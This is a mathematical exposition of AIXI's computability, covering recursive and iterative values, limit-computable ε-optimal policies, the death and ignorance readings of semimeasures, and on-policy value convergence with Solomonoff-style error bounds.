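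If the horizon is also finite, exact planning becomes decidable, because the program can evaluate the whole tree in fractions. It can still be hard to compute. Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) that deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the description. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest among those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. Leike and Hutter also cite a later result by Sabbadin and colleagues (2007) that the problem remains this hard even if the agent's actions never change the hidden state and only gather information about it.

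## How uncomputable AIXI's values and actions are

AIXI plans in the universal mixture $\xi$ instead of a known environment. No program can compute $\xi$, and $\xi$ is not a measure, so the method that gives computable $\varepsilon$-optimal policies in a known environment fails at its first step. Leike and Hutter analyzed how this affects the computability of AIXI's predictions, values and actions. Two other difficulties can raise the problem's level of uncomputability. The first is exact ties between actions, which matter only if the agent must be exactly optimal. The second is a definition of value that counts rewards only in futures that never end, and using a different definition removes it.

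### The mixture and its predictions

The mixture $\xi$ is lower semicomputable but not computable. This is easiest to show for Solomonoff's $M$ on sequences of 0s and 1s. If a program could compute $M$, we could use it to print a sequence in which every symbol had a probability of at most 0.6 under $M$, given the symbols before it. Such a symbol always exists, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to at most 1. The first $t$ symbols would then have a probability of at most $0.6^t$. But the sequence would be computable, so by dominance the probability of its first $t$ symbols could never fall below some fixed positive number, however large $t$ was. The same argument works for $\xi$, with percepts in place of symbols.

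AIXI plans with conditional probabilities. Write $\nu(h)$ for $\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$, the probability of the percepts in $h$ given its actions. The prediction for the next percept is then

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \frac{\xi(hae)}{\xi(h)}.$$

Like the conditional probabilities of $M$, this prediction is limit computable, and a guess at it can be too high or too low.

No program can approximate all such predictions from below. Leike and Hutter give a short proof for $M$, which they credit to Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose such a program existed. We could then build a sequence in stages. At each stage, we search the extensions of the current string until we find one where the program's lower bound on the probability that the next symbol is 0 exceeds 1/2, then append a 1 to that extension. The search always succeeds because another 0 is very likely under $M$ after a long enough run of 0s. The resulting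 sequence is computable, so the probabilities of its symbols under $M$ must approach 1. But infinitely many of its 1s have a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

### Iterative and recursive value

The value defined at the start, which satisfies a step-by-step recursion, is called the recursive value. Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence defined AIXI with a different formula, the iterative value. With $a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots$ standing for the actions of policy $\pi$, the two are

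$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \sum_{e_{t:k}} \frac{\nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})}{\nu(h)}\, \gamma_k r_k \qquad \text{(recursive)},$$

$$W^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_{t:m}} \frac{\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})}{\nu(h)} \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k \qquad \text{(iterative)}.$$

The recursive value multiplies the reward at step $k$ by the probability of the history up to step $k$. The iterative value multiplies it by the probability of the history up to a later step $m$, and then lets $m$ grow without limit. If $\nu$ is a measure, every history continues and the two values are equal. If $\nu$ is only a semimeasure, histories can end, and the iterative value excludes all rewards from histories that end, even those the agent received long before the end.

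Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with two actions. Action $\alpha$ brings reward 1, after which the environment ends. Action $\beta$ brings a small reward $\varepsilon$, after which the environment continues forever with reward 0. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the next reward carries a tenth of the total weight:

| Action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
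| $\alpha$: reward 1, then the environment ends | 0.1 | 0 |
| $\beta$: reward $\varepsilon$, then 0 forever | $0.1\,\varepsilon$ | $0.1\,\varepsilon$ |

An agent that maximises the iterative value takes $\beta$ however small $\varepsilon$ is, so it does not maximise expected reward. Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative formula was the natural choice because it extends the usual search through a finite game tree. The formula fails only because a semimeasure can assign positive probability to the interaction ending.

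The recursive value is also easier to approximate. To see why, multiply the optimal value by its denominator $\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)$ and look $k$ steps ahead:

$$N_0(h) = 0, \qquad N_k(h) = \max_a \sum_e \bigl(\gamma_t r\, \nu(hae) + N_{k-1}(hae)\bigr), \qquad V^*_\nu(h) = \lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{N_k(h)}{\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)}.$$

Rewards are never negative, so neither looking one step further nor improving the lower bounds on the probabilities and discount weights can lower $N_k(h)$. A program that does both at once therefore produces approximations that rise towards the true numerator. The denominator can also be approximated from below, and the quotient of the two approximations converges. The optimal recursive value is therefore limit computable for every lower semicomputable environment, including $\xi$.

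The corresponding numerator for the iterative value can fall as $m$ grows, and the fall can come arbitrarily late. In the example, action $\alpha$ contributes $\gamma_1$ at $m = 1$ and nothing from $m = 2$ onward. Now suppose that $\alpha$ brings reward 1, and that the environment afterwards produces a new percept, with reward 0, each time program $p_n$ prints another symbol. The recursive value of $\alpha$ is 0.1 for every $n$. The iterative value is 0.1 if $p_n$ prints forever and 0 if it does not. Knowing the iterative value to within 0.04 would therefore be enough to decide whether $p_n$ prints forever, and no program's guesses about that converge to the right answer for every $n$.

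Discounting doesn't make the iterative value easier to compute. The calculation can't safely be cut off at the effective horizon, because an environment that stops after the horizon cancels the rewards before it. This problem disappears when the agent has a finite lifetime with a fixed last step, and Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that such a lifetime lowers the iterative agent by one level of the hierarchy.

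### From values to actions

A program with an oracle for the halting problem could plan almost as if it were in a known computable environment. To find $\xi(h)$ to within 0.001, it would use the oracle to check whether the approximation from below ever exceeds 0.001, then 0.002, and so on, since each check is a halting question. It could determine the remaining discount weight $\Gamma_t$ in the same way, cut the tree at the effective horizon, and take the action with the highest estimate. The recursive value counts the missing probability as reward 0, so it causes no problem. If the tolerance shrinks over time so that the losses add up to less than $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal in $\xi$.

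An ordinary program can imitate this calculation without the oracle. Wherever the calculation depends on whether some program halts, the imitation runs that program for $k$ steps and treats it as never halting if it has not halted by then. It then repeats the whole calculation with a larger $k$. For any one history, the true calculation makes only finitely many oracle queries, so from some $k$ onward all the answers are correct and the proposed action stops changing. So there is a limit computable $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon, the main positive result of the 2015 paper. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ may shrink to 0 over time at any computable rate.

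Exact AIXI is one level higher, at $\Delta^0_3$, because even with the oracle, a program can only produce guesses that converge to an optimal action. Ties between actions cause this problem, as they do in a known environment. With the iterative value, the program needs a stronger oracle just to calculate values, so both versions of the agent move up one level.

### Why no program computes AIXI

The limit computable policy cannot be replaced by a computable one. Leike and Hutter first prove this for exact optimality. Suppose a program computes a policy $\pi$ that is optimal in $\xi$. Let $\mu$ be the environment that gives reward 0 as long as every action agrees with $\pi$, and reward 1 forever from the first action that deviates. Simulating $\mu$ only requires running $\pi$ and comparing actions, so $\mu$ is computable and has some weight $w_\mu > 0$ in the mixture.

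When $\pi$ acts in $\mu$, it never deviates from itself, so all its rewards are 0 and its true value is 0. Results about how AIXI learns show that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value on the history it generates. The estimate therefore converges to 0, so after some history $h$ we have $V^*_\xi(h) < w_\mu$.

But deviating at $h$ has a higher value than that. Every percept so far had probability 1 under $\mu$, so the weight of $\mu$ has not fallen: it is $w(\mu \mid h) = w_\mu / \xi(h) \ge w_\mu$. In $\mu$, deviating now brings reward 1 forever, and in all other environments it brings at least 0. Hence

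$$w_\mu \;>\; V^*_\xi(h) \;\ge\; w(\mu \mid h)\cdot 1 \;\ge\; w_\mu,$$

which is impossible. The proof uses no special property of the universal machine, so AIXI is uncomputable for all of them. Leike and Hutter note that an analogous argument works for the iterative value.

This argument does not fully cover approximate optimality, since a policy may neglect an environment whose weight is below $\varepsilon$. We can cover this case by modifying the environment. Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, and let the reward at each step be 0 if the action is the one $\pi$ would take after that history, and 1 otherwise. The agent can now earn a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it did before. Again, let $w_\mu$ be the weight of this environment. For any small $\delta > 0$, there is a history $h$ after which $\xi$ gives the environment's true percepts a probability of at least $1-\delta$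 over any number of steps, whatever the agent does. If there were no such $h$, we could extend every history by a finite block of actions for which this probability was below $1-\delta$. After $n$ such blocks, the true percepts would have a probability below $(1-\delta)^n$ under $\xi$. For large $n$ this contradicts dominance, which keeps the probability at or above $w_\mu$.

After this $h$, following $\pi$ has a value of at most $\delta$ under $\xi$, while always choosing a different action from $\pi$'s has a value of at least $1-\delta$. The policy $\pi$ therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least $1-2\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, no computable deterministic policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal in $\xi$ for any $\varepsilon < 1$, on any universal machine. Following $\pi$ might never produce $h$, but $\varepsilon$-optimality requires values within $\varepsilon$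 of optimal at every history.

### Lower bounds for specially built machines

Leike and Hutter also prove that approximating AIXI can be as hard as the halting problem, but only for a universal machine built for the purpose. They start from an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ until the agent has seen $n$ observations of 1 followed by a 0. If the agent then takes $\alpha$, it gets reward 1/2 forever. If it takes $\beta$, the environment runs program $p_n$ before producing another percept. If $p_n$ halts, the agent gets reward 1 forever. If not, the agent receives no further percepts. The running time of $p_n$ does not delay the reward, because each percept takes one time step.

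The proof then defines a new universal mixture $\xi' = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac18\xi$. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to the history so far, their posterior weights are 4/5 and 1/5. If $p_n$ halts, $\beta$ has value at least 4/5, while $\alpha$ has value at most $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac15 = \tfrac35$. If $p_n$ never halts, $\alpha$ has value at least 2/5 and $\beta$ at most 1/5. In both cases, the value of the wrong action is at least 1/5 below that of the right one. A policy within the proof's tolerance of 1/9 of the optimum therefore takes $\beta$ exactly when $p_n$ halts.

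For the iterative value, a similar construction makes $\beta$ give reward 1 as long as a program keeps printing. Taking the right action then requires knowing whether the program prints forever. The next table gives Leike and Hutter's bounds for AIXI with an infinite horizon.

| Value | Policy | Upper bound, all machines | Lower bound, some machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Exactly optimal | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
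| Recursive | $\varepsilon$-optimal | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
| Iterative | Exactly optimal | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Pi^0_2$-hard |
| Iterative | $\varepsilon$-optimal | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Pi^0_2$-hard |

Level $\Delta^0_4$ is like $\Delta^0_3$, but with an oracle that also answers whether a program prints forever. The entries in the last column depend on the choice of machine. In all four rows, a policy cannot be computable for any machine.

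Leike and Hutter say in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. This follows from the last column for the iterative value, at least on the machines concerned, but not for the recursive value, because some $\Sigma^0_1$-hard problems, such as the halting problem, are limit computable.

A stronger theorem about exact optimality concerns a particular semicomputable environment, not AIXI. In that environment, $\beta$ gives reward 1 forever, and $\alpha$ ties with it exactly when every program on an infinite list halts. Computing an optimal policy that prefers $\alpha$ in ties requires solving a $\Pi^0_2$-hard problem. But always taking $\beta$ is also optimal there and is trivially computable, so the difficulty comes from the tie-breaking rule, not from optimality.

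One proof, which covers some universal mixtures, uses inseparable sets. Let $A$ be the set of all $n$ for which the $n$-th program with access to a halting oracle stops with output 0 on input $n$, and let $B$ be the corresponding set for output 1. By the earlier self-reference argument, no program with this oracle separates $A$ from $B$, so no limit computable policy can either. For each $n$, a program can generate an infinite list of ordinary programs such that $n$ is in $A$ exactly when at least one of them never halts. It can generate another such list for $B$.

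The argument uses an environment that shows the agent a number $n$, receives an action, and picks a position $i$ on the lists with probability $2^{-i}$. If the agent took $\beta$, the environment waits for the $i$-th program on the list for $A$ to halt and then gives reward 1 forever. If the agent took $\alpha$, it does the same with the list for $B$. For $n$ in $A$, action $\alpha$ has value 1 and $\beta$ has value less than 1, and for $n$ in $B$ the reverse holds. Mixing this environment with equal parts of $\xi$ and a copy of $\xi$ in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ swap roles at this one decision gives a mixture that is still universal. Together, $\xi$ and its copy respond identically to both actions, so only the new environment can make one action better. None of the mixture's exactly optimal policies is limit computable. The argument does not prove this for every universal mixture.

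### Using an estimate that only converges

A limit computable AIXI would be a program that displays a proposed action and keeps revising it. After a day, it might estimate the value of going left at 0.62 and going right at 0.58. After a week, a hypothesis that had so far produced no output might print the whole history, gain most of the weight, and make the estimate for going right the higher of the two.

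For each history the revisions eventually stop, but no second program can compute, for every history, a time after which the proposed action no longer changes. If one could, we could run the first program until that time and read off the action, which would give us a computable $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, and no such policy exists. For the same reason, no program can give value estimates for every history with correct error bounds that shrink to 0 as it keeps running. It can always give the bounds 0 and 1, and on some histories it may be able to give tighter ones.

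Limit computability, which Leike and Hutter require of any ideal agent, is a weak requirement because it guarantees nothing about how good an algorithm's current proposal is. Time-bounded variants of AIXI finish computing, but they consider only a limited set of programs.

### What the missing probability is worth

All the results for the recursive value assume that the probability missing from a semimeasure is worth 0. Leike and Hutter leave open whether this is reasonable. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defend an interpretation on which it is. They define the agent's probability of dying after history $h$ and action $a$ as

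$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

They then add a death percept to the environment. It has reward 0 and probability $L_\nu(ha)$, and once it appears, it repeats forever. The extended environment is a proper measure, and they prove that every policy has the same value in it as in the original. An agent can therefore take death into account without representing it explicitly.

On this reading, the zero point of the reward scale matters. Under a proper measure, subtracting 1 from every reward does not change which policies are optimal. But suppose one action brings reward 1/2 forever and another ends the interaction at once. Their values are 1/2 and 0, so the agent stays alive. After subtracting 1 from every reward, the values are $-1/2$ and 0, because there are no rewards to subtract from once the interaction has ended, so the agent ends it. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent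 that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death when rewards are non-negative and some action has a positive value, and seeks such a death when rewards are negative.

AIXI's estimate of its risk of death can be badly wrong. Suppose that every step carries a 1/2 chance of death. The mixture contains this environment and also a twin that produces the same percepts but never stops. Each step the agent survives halves the weight of the true environment relative to the twin, so after 20 steps the ratio has fallen by a factor of about a million. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the true environment, and a dead agent can't learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimated probability of death tends to 0 on the history the agent lives through, whatever the true risk. The estimate can stay high for actions the agent never takes, such as jumping off a cliff it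 has always avoided. On a long history, the probability missing from $\xi$ is therefore a poor measure of the agent's actual danger.

On the ignorance reading of Wyeth and Hutter, a semimeasure $\nu$ stands for a whole set of measures, called its core, which contains every measure $p$ that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. A cautious agent evaluates a policy by the worst measure in the core. For a bounded utility function $f$ on infinite histories, this worst-case expectation equals a generalised average called the Choquet integral:

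$$\oint f \, d\nu = \min_{p \,\in\, \mathrm{Core}(\nu)} \int f \, dp.$$

The result equals the recursive value if the lowest possible reward is 0. Otherwise the two readings can lead to different actions. In the environment with a safe and a perilous action, the safe action gave a reward of 1/2 and the perilous one gave 1. On the death reading, the safe policy had value 1/2 and the perilous policy had value 1/3. If the lowest possible reward is 1/2, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. This adds $\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-t+1} = \tfrac13$ to the value of the perilous policy, raising it to 2/3, so the agent prefers that policy. Wyeth and Hutter point out that viewing the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

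The ignorance reading has somewhat better computability properties. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value, measured from the outset, is lower semicomputable if the environment and the utility function are both lower semicomputable and the utility function is also continuous. Continuity here means that events far enough in the future hardly affect the utility. On the death reading, this result can fail when rewards are negative. For example, if all rewards lie between $-1$ and 0, a program can approximate the value from above but generally not from below. The value is still limit computable, because the calculation with the oracle needs only bounded rewards and an effective horizon.

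This improvement does not carry over to AIXI's actions. After a history $h$, the agent divides by $\xi(h)$, and the result often can no longer be approximated from below. The agent can skip the division, since $\xi(h)$ is the same for every action and does not affect their order. But it must still compare two values whose approximations may both keep rising, and the lower one may overtake the other at any time. Wyeth and Hutter therefore say that their result does not directly improve on the limit computable $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI.

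One can also rescale the predictions at every step so that they add up to 1, a method that goes back to Solomonoff. Leike and Hutter show that the rescaled $M$ is still limit computable. The same holds for $\xi$, and with a computable discount the oracle calculation again gives a limit computable $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. If one instead keeps only the programs that print forever, the resulting version of $M$ is not even limit computable for some universal machines. Assigning the missing probability a different value between 0 and 1 does not make AIXI computable either. At the history used to rule out computable $\varepsilon$-optimal policies, at most $\delta$ of the probability is missing, so its value can hardly affect the comparison.

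## Why AIXI's value estimates become accurate on its own history

No program can compute AIXI's estimate of its own future reward, but the estimate is still a definite number that can be right or wrong. The proof that AIXI is uncomputable relied on a fact about it: as the history grows, the estimate approaches the true value of the policy that the agent follows. More generally, let $\pi$ be any policy, and let the true environment $\mu$ have positive weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture $\xi$. Then

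$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ with } \mu^\pi\text{-probability } 1.$$

The first term is the value that an agent with belief $\xi$ expects from $\pi$, and the second is the actual value of $\pi$. This result is called on-policy value convergence.

### Learning a payment rate

A mixture of two environments shows how the estimate improves. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the high-reward environment and 0.4 in the low-reward one, independently of the past. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent starts with a weight of 0.01 on the high-reward environment and 0.99 on the low-reward one, so it initially assigns probability $0.01 \cdot 0.9 + 0.99 \cdot 0.4 = 0.405$ to a reward of 1 after taking $\alpha$.

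Suppose the agent takes $\alpha$ ten times and gets nine payments. The sequence it saw has probability $0.9^9 \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.0387$ in the generous environment and $0.4^9 \cdot 0.6 \approx 0.000157$ in the stingy one. The weight of the generous environment is now

$$\frac{0.01 \cdot 0.0387}{0.01 \cdot 0.0387 + 0.99 \cdot 0.000157} \approx 0.71,$$

and the estimated chance of a payment is $0.71 \cdot 0.9 + 0.29 \cdot 0.4 \approx 0.76$. For a policy that always takes $\alpha$, this is also the estimated value under any discount, because the expected reward is the same at every future step.

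If the generous environment is true, the estimate is still 0.14 too low. Every payment multiplies the odds in favour of the generous environment by 2.25, and every miss divides them by 6. At a payment rate of 0.9, the odds grow by about 73% per trial in the long run. After 20 trials with 18 payments, the generous environment has a weight of 0.998 and the estimate is 0.899.

The universal mixture contains infinitely many environments, and some of them may respond exactly like the true one to everything the agent ever does. The weight of the true environment then never approaches 1, so the general proof cannot depend on it doing so.

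### Dominance under any policy

The mixture $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as each of them: $\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$. Multiplying both sides by the probabilities with which $\pi$ chooses the actions gives

$$\xi^\pi(h) \;\ge\; w_\mu\, \mu^\pi(h) \qquad \text{for every history } h.$$

The policy contributes the same factors to both sides, so the constant $w_\mu$ does not depend on $\pi$. Nor does $\pi$ need to be computable. This is essential for AIXI, whose policy is uncomputable. An agent that also predicted its own actions would need a hypothesis that covers both its policy and its environment. Game theorists say that a belief that dominates the truth in this way contains a grain of truth.

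With probability 1, the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number forever, even after a run of bad luck. The weight after history $h$ is $w_\mu$ divided by the ratio $\xi^\pi(h)/\mu^\pi(h)$. This ratio starts at 1 or less, and under $\mu^\pi$ its expected next value is never higher than its current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with these properties has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$. So the chance that the true environment's weight ever falls to a thousandth of its initial value is at most 1 in 1,000. In the payment example, three misses at the start have probability 0.001 in the generous environment, and they cut its weight from 0.01 to about 0.00005.

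### Merging of opinions

To compare the agent's predictions with the truth, let

$$D(h) = \sup_A \bigl|\xi^\pi(A \mid h) - \mu^\pi(A \mid h)\bigr|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events in the future, including events that depend on infinitely many steps. This is the total variation distance between the two history distributions, given $h$. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that it tends to 0 with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1 if every event that has probability 0 under $\xi^\pi$ also has probability 0 under $\mu^\pi$. Dominance guarantees this condition, because it extends from histories to all events. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), take this route from dominance to merging for every policy.

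QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* contains a full proof of the theorem, and the proof becomes simpler under dominance. We treat $\xi^\pi$ as a measure for now and write $w_t$ for the weight of the true environment after $h_{<t}$. Under the agent's own belief $\xi^\pi$, the expected next weight always equals the current one. If the agent expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident now. Since $w_t$ is also bounded, a theorem of Joseph Doob implies that it converges to a limit $w_\infty$ with probability 1 under $\xi^\pi$.

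The limit contains everything that the infinite future reveals about $\mu$. By Bayes' rule, $\mu^\pi$ makes an infinite future $w_\infty/w_t$ times as likely as $\xi^\pi$ does. The total variation distance is half the average amount by which this factor differs from 1:

$$D(h_{<t}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\xi}^{\pi}\bigl[\,|w_\infty - w_t| \,\big|\, h_{<t}\bigr]}{2\,w_t}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the agent expects its weight on $\mu$ to change. It tends to 0 because the weights are bounded and converge. The denominator stays away from 0 because, with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1, the true environment keeps a positive weight. The distance therefore tends to 0. (In the general theorem, the likelihood ratio can be arbitrarily large, so QuantEcon has to treat its large values separately. Dominance caps it at $1/w_\mu$.)

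The formula also explains why the agent need not identify the true environment. Suppose that only two environments remain, that they differ only in what action $\beta$ would do, and that the policy never takes $\beta$. The weight of the true environment may then stay at 0.3 forever. The agent does not expect this weight to change, so the formula gives a distance of 0. In the payment example, by contrast, enough trials would identify the true environment, so $w_\infty$ is either 0 or 1 and the distance is $1 - w_t$. After nine payments in ten trials, the distance is 0.29.

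Merging can give an agent accurate beliefs about infinitely many future observations. Leike illustrates this with the old puzzle of how someone who has seen finitely many ravens can become confident that all ravens are black. If the true distribution never produces a raven of another colour, then the event that no such raven ever appears has true probability 1, so under merging the predictor's probability for it must also approach 1.

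### From predictions to values

A value is the expectation of the normalised discounted reward still to come, a number $X$ between 0 and 1. Its expectation is the integral of the probability that $X$ exceeds $x$, as $x$ runs from 0 to 1. For each $x$, "$X$ exceeds $x$" is an event about the future, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most $D(h)$. Hence

$$\bigl|V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h)\bigr| \;\le\; \int_0^1 \bigl|\xi^\pi(X > x \mid h) - \mu^\pi(X > x \mid h)\bigr|\,dx \;\le\; D(h).$$

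The value error tends to 0 because $D(h_{<t})$ does. Hutter's 2005 book contains a weaker version, in which the average error tends to 0. Leike proved convergence with probability 1.

To apply the theorem to AIXI, let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy. This policy is optimal in $\xi$, so $V^\pi_\xi$ equals $V^*_\xi$, the value that the agent maximises. If this value is 0.62 late in a typical history, the policy's true expected reward from then on is close to 0.62.

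The total variation bound can be very loose. In the payment example, the distance after ten trials is 0.29 and the value error is 0.14. A simulation by QuantEcon gives a wider gap. Two observers start out expecting heads with probabilities 1/9 and 8/9. After they watch 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the total variation distance between their beliefs about the future is still 0.23, but their probabilities for heads on the next flip differ by only $7/609 \approx 0.011$. If heads gave a reward of 1, their value estimates would differ by the same 0.011. The total variation distance is much larger because it covers all future flips, and small differences in the predicted frequency show up clearly only over very many flips.

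The theorem holds for every discount because the predictions merge over the whole future. If they became accurate only over a fixed number of steps, such as the next 100, the theorem would require a bounded effective horizon. This weaker accuracy is enough for Leike's proof under geometric discounting, but not under power discounting, where the effective horizon keeps growing.

### Histories that can end

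The mixture $\xi$ is only a semimeasure, so $\xi^\pi$ assigns some probability to histories that stop. Adding the death percept of Martin and colleagues turns $\xi^\pi$ into a measure without changing any value. If $\mu$ is a measure, it assigns this percept probability zero, so dominance still holds and the argument remains valid.

This also means that, after a long history, the estimated value of the policy $\pi$ actually followed is almost the same whether one reads the missing probability as death or as ignorance. The event "the interaction ends at some later step" has true probability 0, so its probability under $\xi^\pi$ must tend to 0. Rescaling the predictions to sum to 1 doesn't cause problems either, because the rescaled $\xi$ still dominates $\mu$. This follows by the same argument Leike uses to show that rescaling a semimeasure never lowers the probability of any string.

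The true environment may be a semimeasure, as in the earlier example of an agent that underestimates its constant risk of death. That example is consistent with the theorem because the agent survives forever with probability 0.

### Solomonoff's error bound

How quickly do the predictions become accurate? Let

$$s_k = \sum_e \bigl(\xi(e \mid h_{<k} a_k) - \mu(e \mid h_{<k} a_k)\bigr)^2$$

be the squared error of the prediction at step $k$, after the action that the agent actually takes. Then

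$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[s_k] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

By dominance, the logarithm of $\mu^\pi(h)/\xi^\pi(h)$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ for every history. The policy's factors cancel, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each percept. The expected value of each term is at least the expected squared error at that step, so the expected squared errors sum to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Solomonoff published a bound of this kind in 1978. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the bound for the distribution $M$ as $K(\mu) \ln 2$ plus a constant.

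If the true environment has weight $2^{-20}$, the total expected squared error over the infinite future is at most $20 \ln 2 \approx 13.9$. An error of 0.1 in the probability of some percept adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of steps with such an error is at most 1,386. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves that the actual number is unlikely to be much higher. Its bound implies that the probability of reaching 2,387 such steps is below 0.7%.

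An even simpler bound holds for deterministic environments. Suppose the agent always guesses the percept it considers most likely. Whenever the guess is wrong, the percept that occurred had a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so $\xi(h)$ falls by at least half. Dominance keeps $\xi(h)$ at or above $2^{-20}$, so the agent can guess wrong at most 20 times, however long it runs.

None of these bounds gives a time step after which the errors stay small. Suppose the environment always produces the same percept. The mixture also contains environments that produce this percept until step $n$ and then a different one, and their weight is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. Most numbers near $2^{1000}$ take about 1,000 bits to specify, but $2^{1000}$ itself takes very few, so the agent assigns a much higher probability to a different percept at step $2^{1000}$ than at most nearby steps. Rathmanner and Hutter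 note that for a deterministic sequence the prediction error is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of the steps. However, for any computable function that tends to 0, including $1/t$, the error exceeds that function at infinitely many steps.

Leike makes the stronger claim that, on such sequences, the error for the next symbol exceeds a certain very slowly falling function at every step. This cannot be right, because the errors have a finite sum and the function has an infinite one. The lower bound holds, up to a constant factor, for the probability that the pattern breaks at the next step or later. The total variation distance therefore falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to 0.

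### Errors in values

The value at step $t$ depends on predictions for many later steps, so the agent can predict the next percept perfectly while its value estimate is badly wrong. For example, an agent might give weight 1/2 to each of two environments, one that gives reward 1 forever and one that gives reward 1 up to step $n$ and 0 afterwards. If the second is true, the agent predicts every percept perfectly until step $n+1$, where it gives each reward probability 1/2. The squared errors add up to 0.5, within the bound of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Before the change, however, the agent overestimates its value at every step. Under power discounting with $\beta = 2$, the overestimate at step $t$ is about $t/(2n)$, so it exceeds 1/4 for about $n/2$ steps. Since $n$ can be any number, no bound that depends only on the weight of the true environment can limit how many steps have a large value error.

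Geometric discounting does allow such a limit. A prediction error at step $k$ affects the value at an earlier step $t$ by at most $\gamma^{k-t}$ times its size, and these factors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Combining this with the bound on the logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\Bigl[\bigl(V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/w_\mu)}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

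For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a weight of $2^{-20}$, the right-hand side is about 693, so the expected number of steps with a value error of at least 0.1 is at most about 69,300. As with the percepts, these steps can occur at any time. Even in an environment that always gives reward 1, no computable error bound that shrinks to 0 holds at every late enough step.

### Which values and histories the theorem covers

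A result that holds with probability 1 can still fail on a set of sequences with probability 0, and these sequences need not be strange. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if, roughly, it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a version of Solomonoff's $M$ and a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for fair coin flips, but on which $M$'s predictions do not converge to 1/2. Their paper left open whether such a sequence exists for every version of $M$.

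The true environment must also have positive weight. Suppose $\alpha$ gives reward at a rate $r$ that no program can compute. Then the true environment is not in the mixture, and the predictions of the whole future do not merge. The agent can still do well, because the mixture contains environments with rational reward rates arbitrarily close to $r$. Leike shows that for coin flips with an uncomputable bias, the prediction errors of $M$ average out to 0 over time. The same argument works for $\xi$ here, so with a bounded effective horizon the value errors also average out to 0.

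The theorem concerns the value of the policy the agent follows, on the history that policy produces. For AIXI, the estimate $V^*_\xi$ approaches $V^\pi_\mu$, the true value of AIXI's own policy, which may be lower than the optimal value $V^*_\mu$. Suppose the agent in the payment example switches permanently to another action after its ten trials. It then gets no more evidence about $\alpha$, so its estimate of the payment rate stays at 0.76, although the true rate is 0.9 or 0.4. The theorem still holds, because the value of a policy that has stopped taking $\alpha$ does not depend on what $\alpha$ would pay.

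## Why accurate value estimates do not guarantee optimal actions

An agent can estimate the value of its own policy exactly and still follow a poor policy, because a better action may go untried.

Suppose that action $\alpha$ brings reward 1/2 at every step until the agent first takes $\beta$. The first $\beta$ brings reward 1 forever in the jackpot environment and reward 0 forever in the trap environment. An agent that gives the jackpot environment a weight of 0.4 expects a value of 0.4 from taking $\beta$ now and 1/2 from never taking it, so it takes $\alpha$. Both environments give this reward with certainty, so the weights do not change and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If the jackpot environment is the true one, the agent expects a value of 1/2 and gets it, but it could have had 1. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) point out in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*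 that a Bayesian agent can miss the optimum even if it has only finitely many deterministic hypotheses and gives all of them positive weight.

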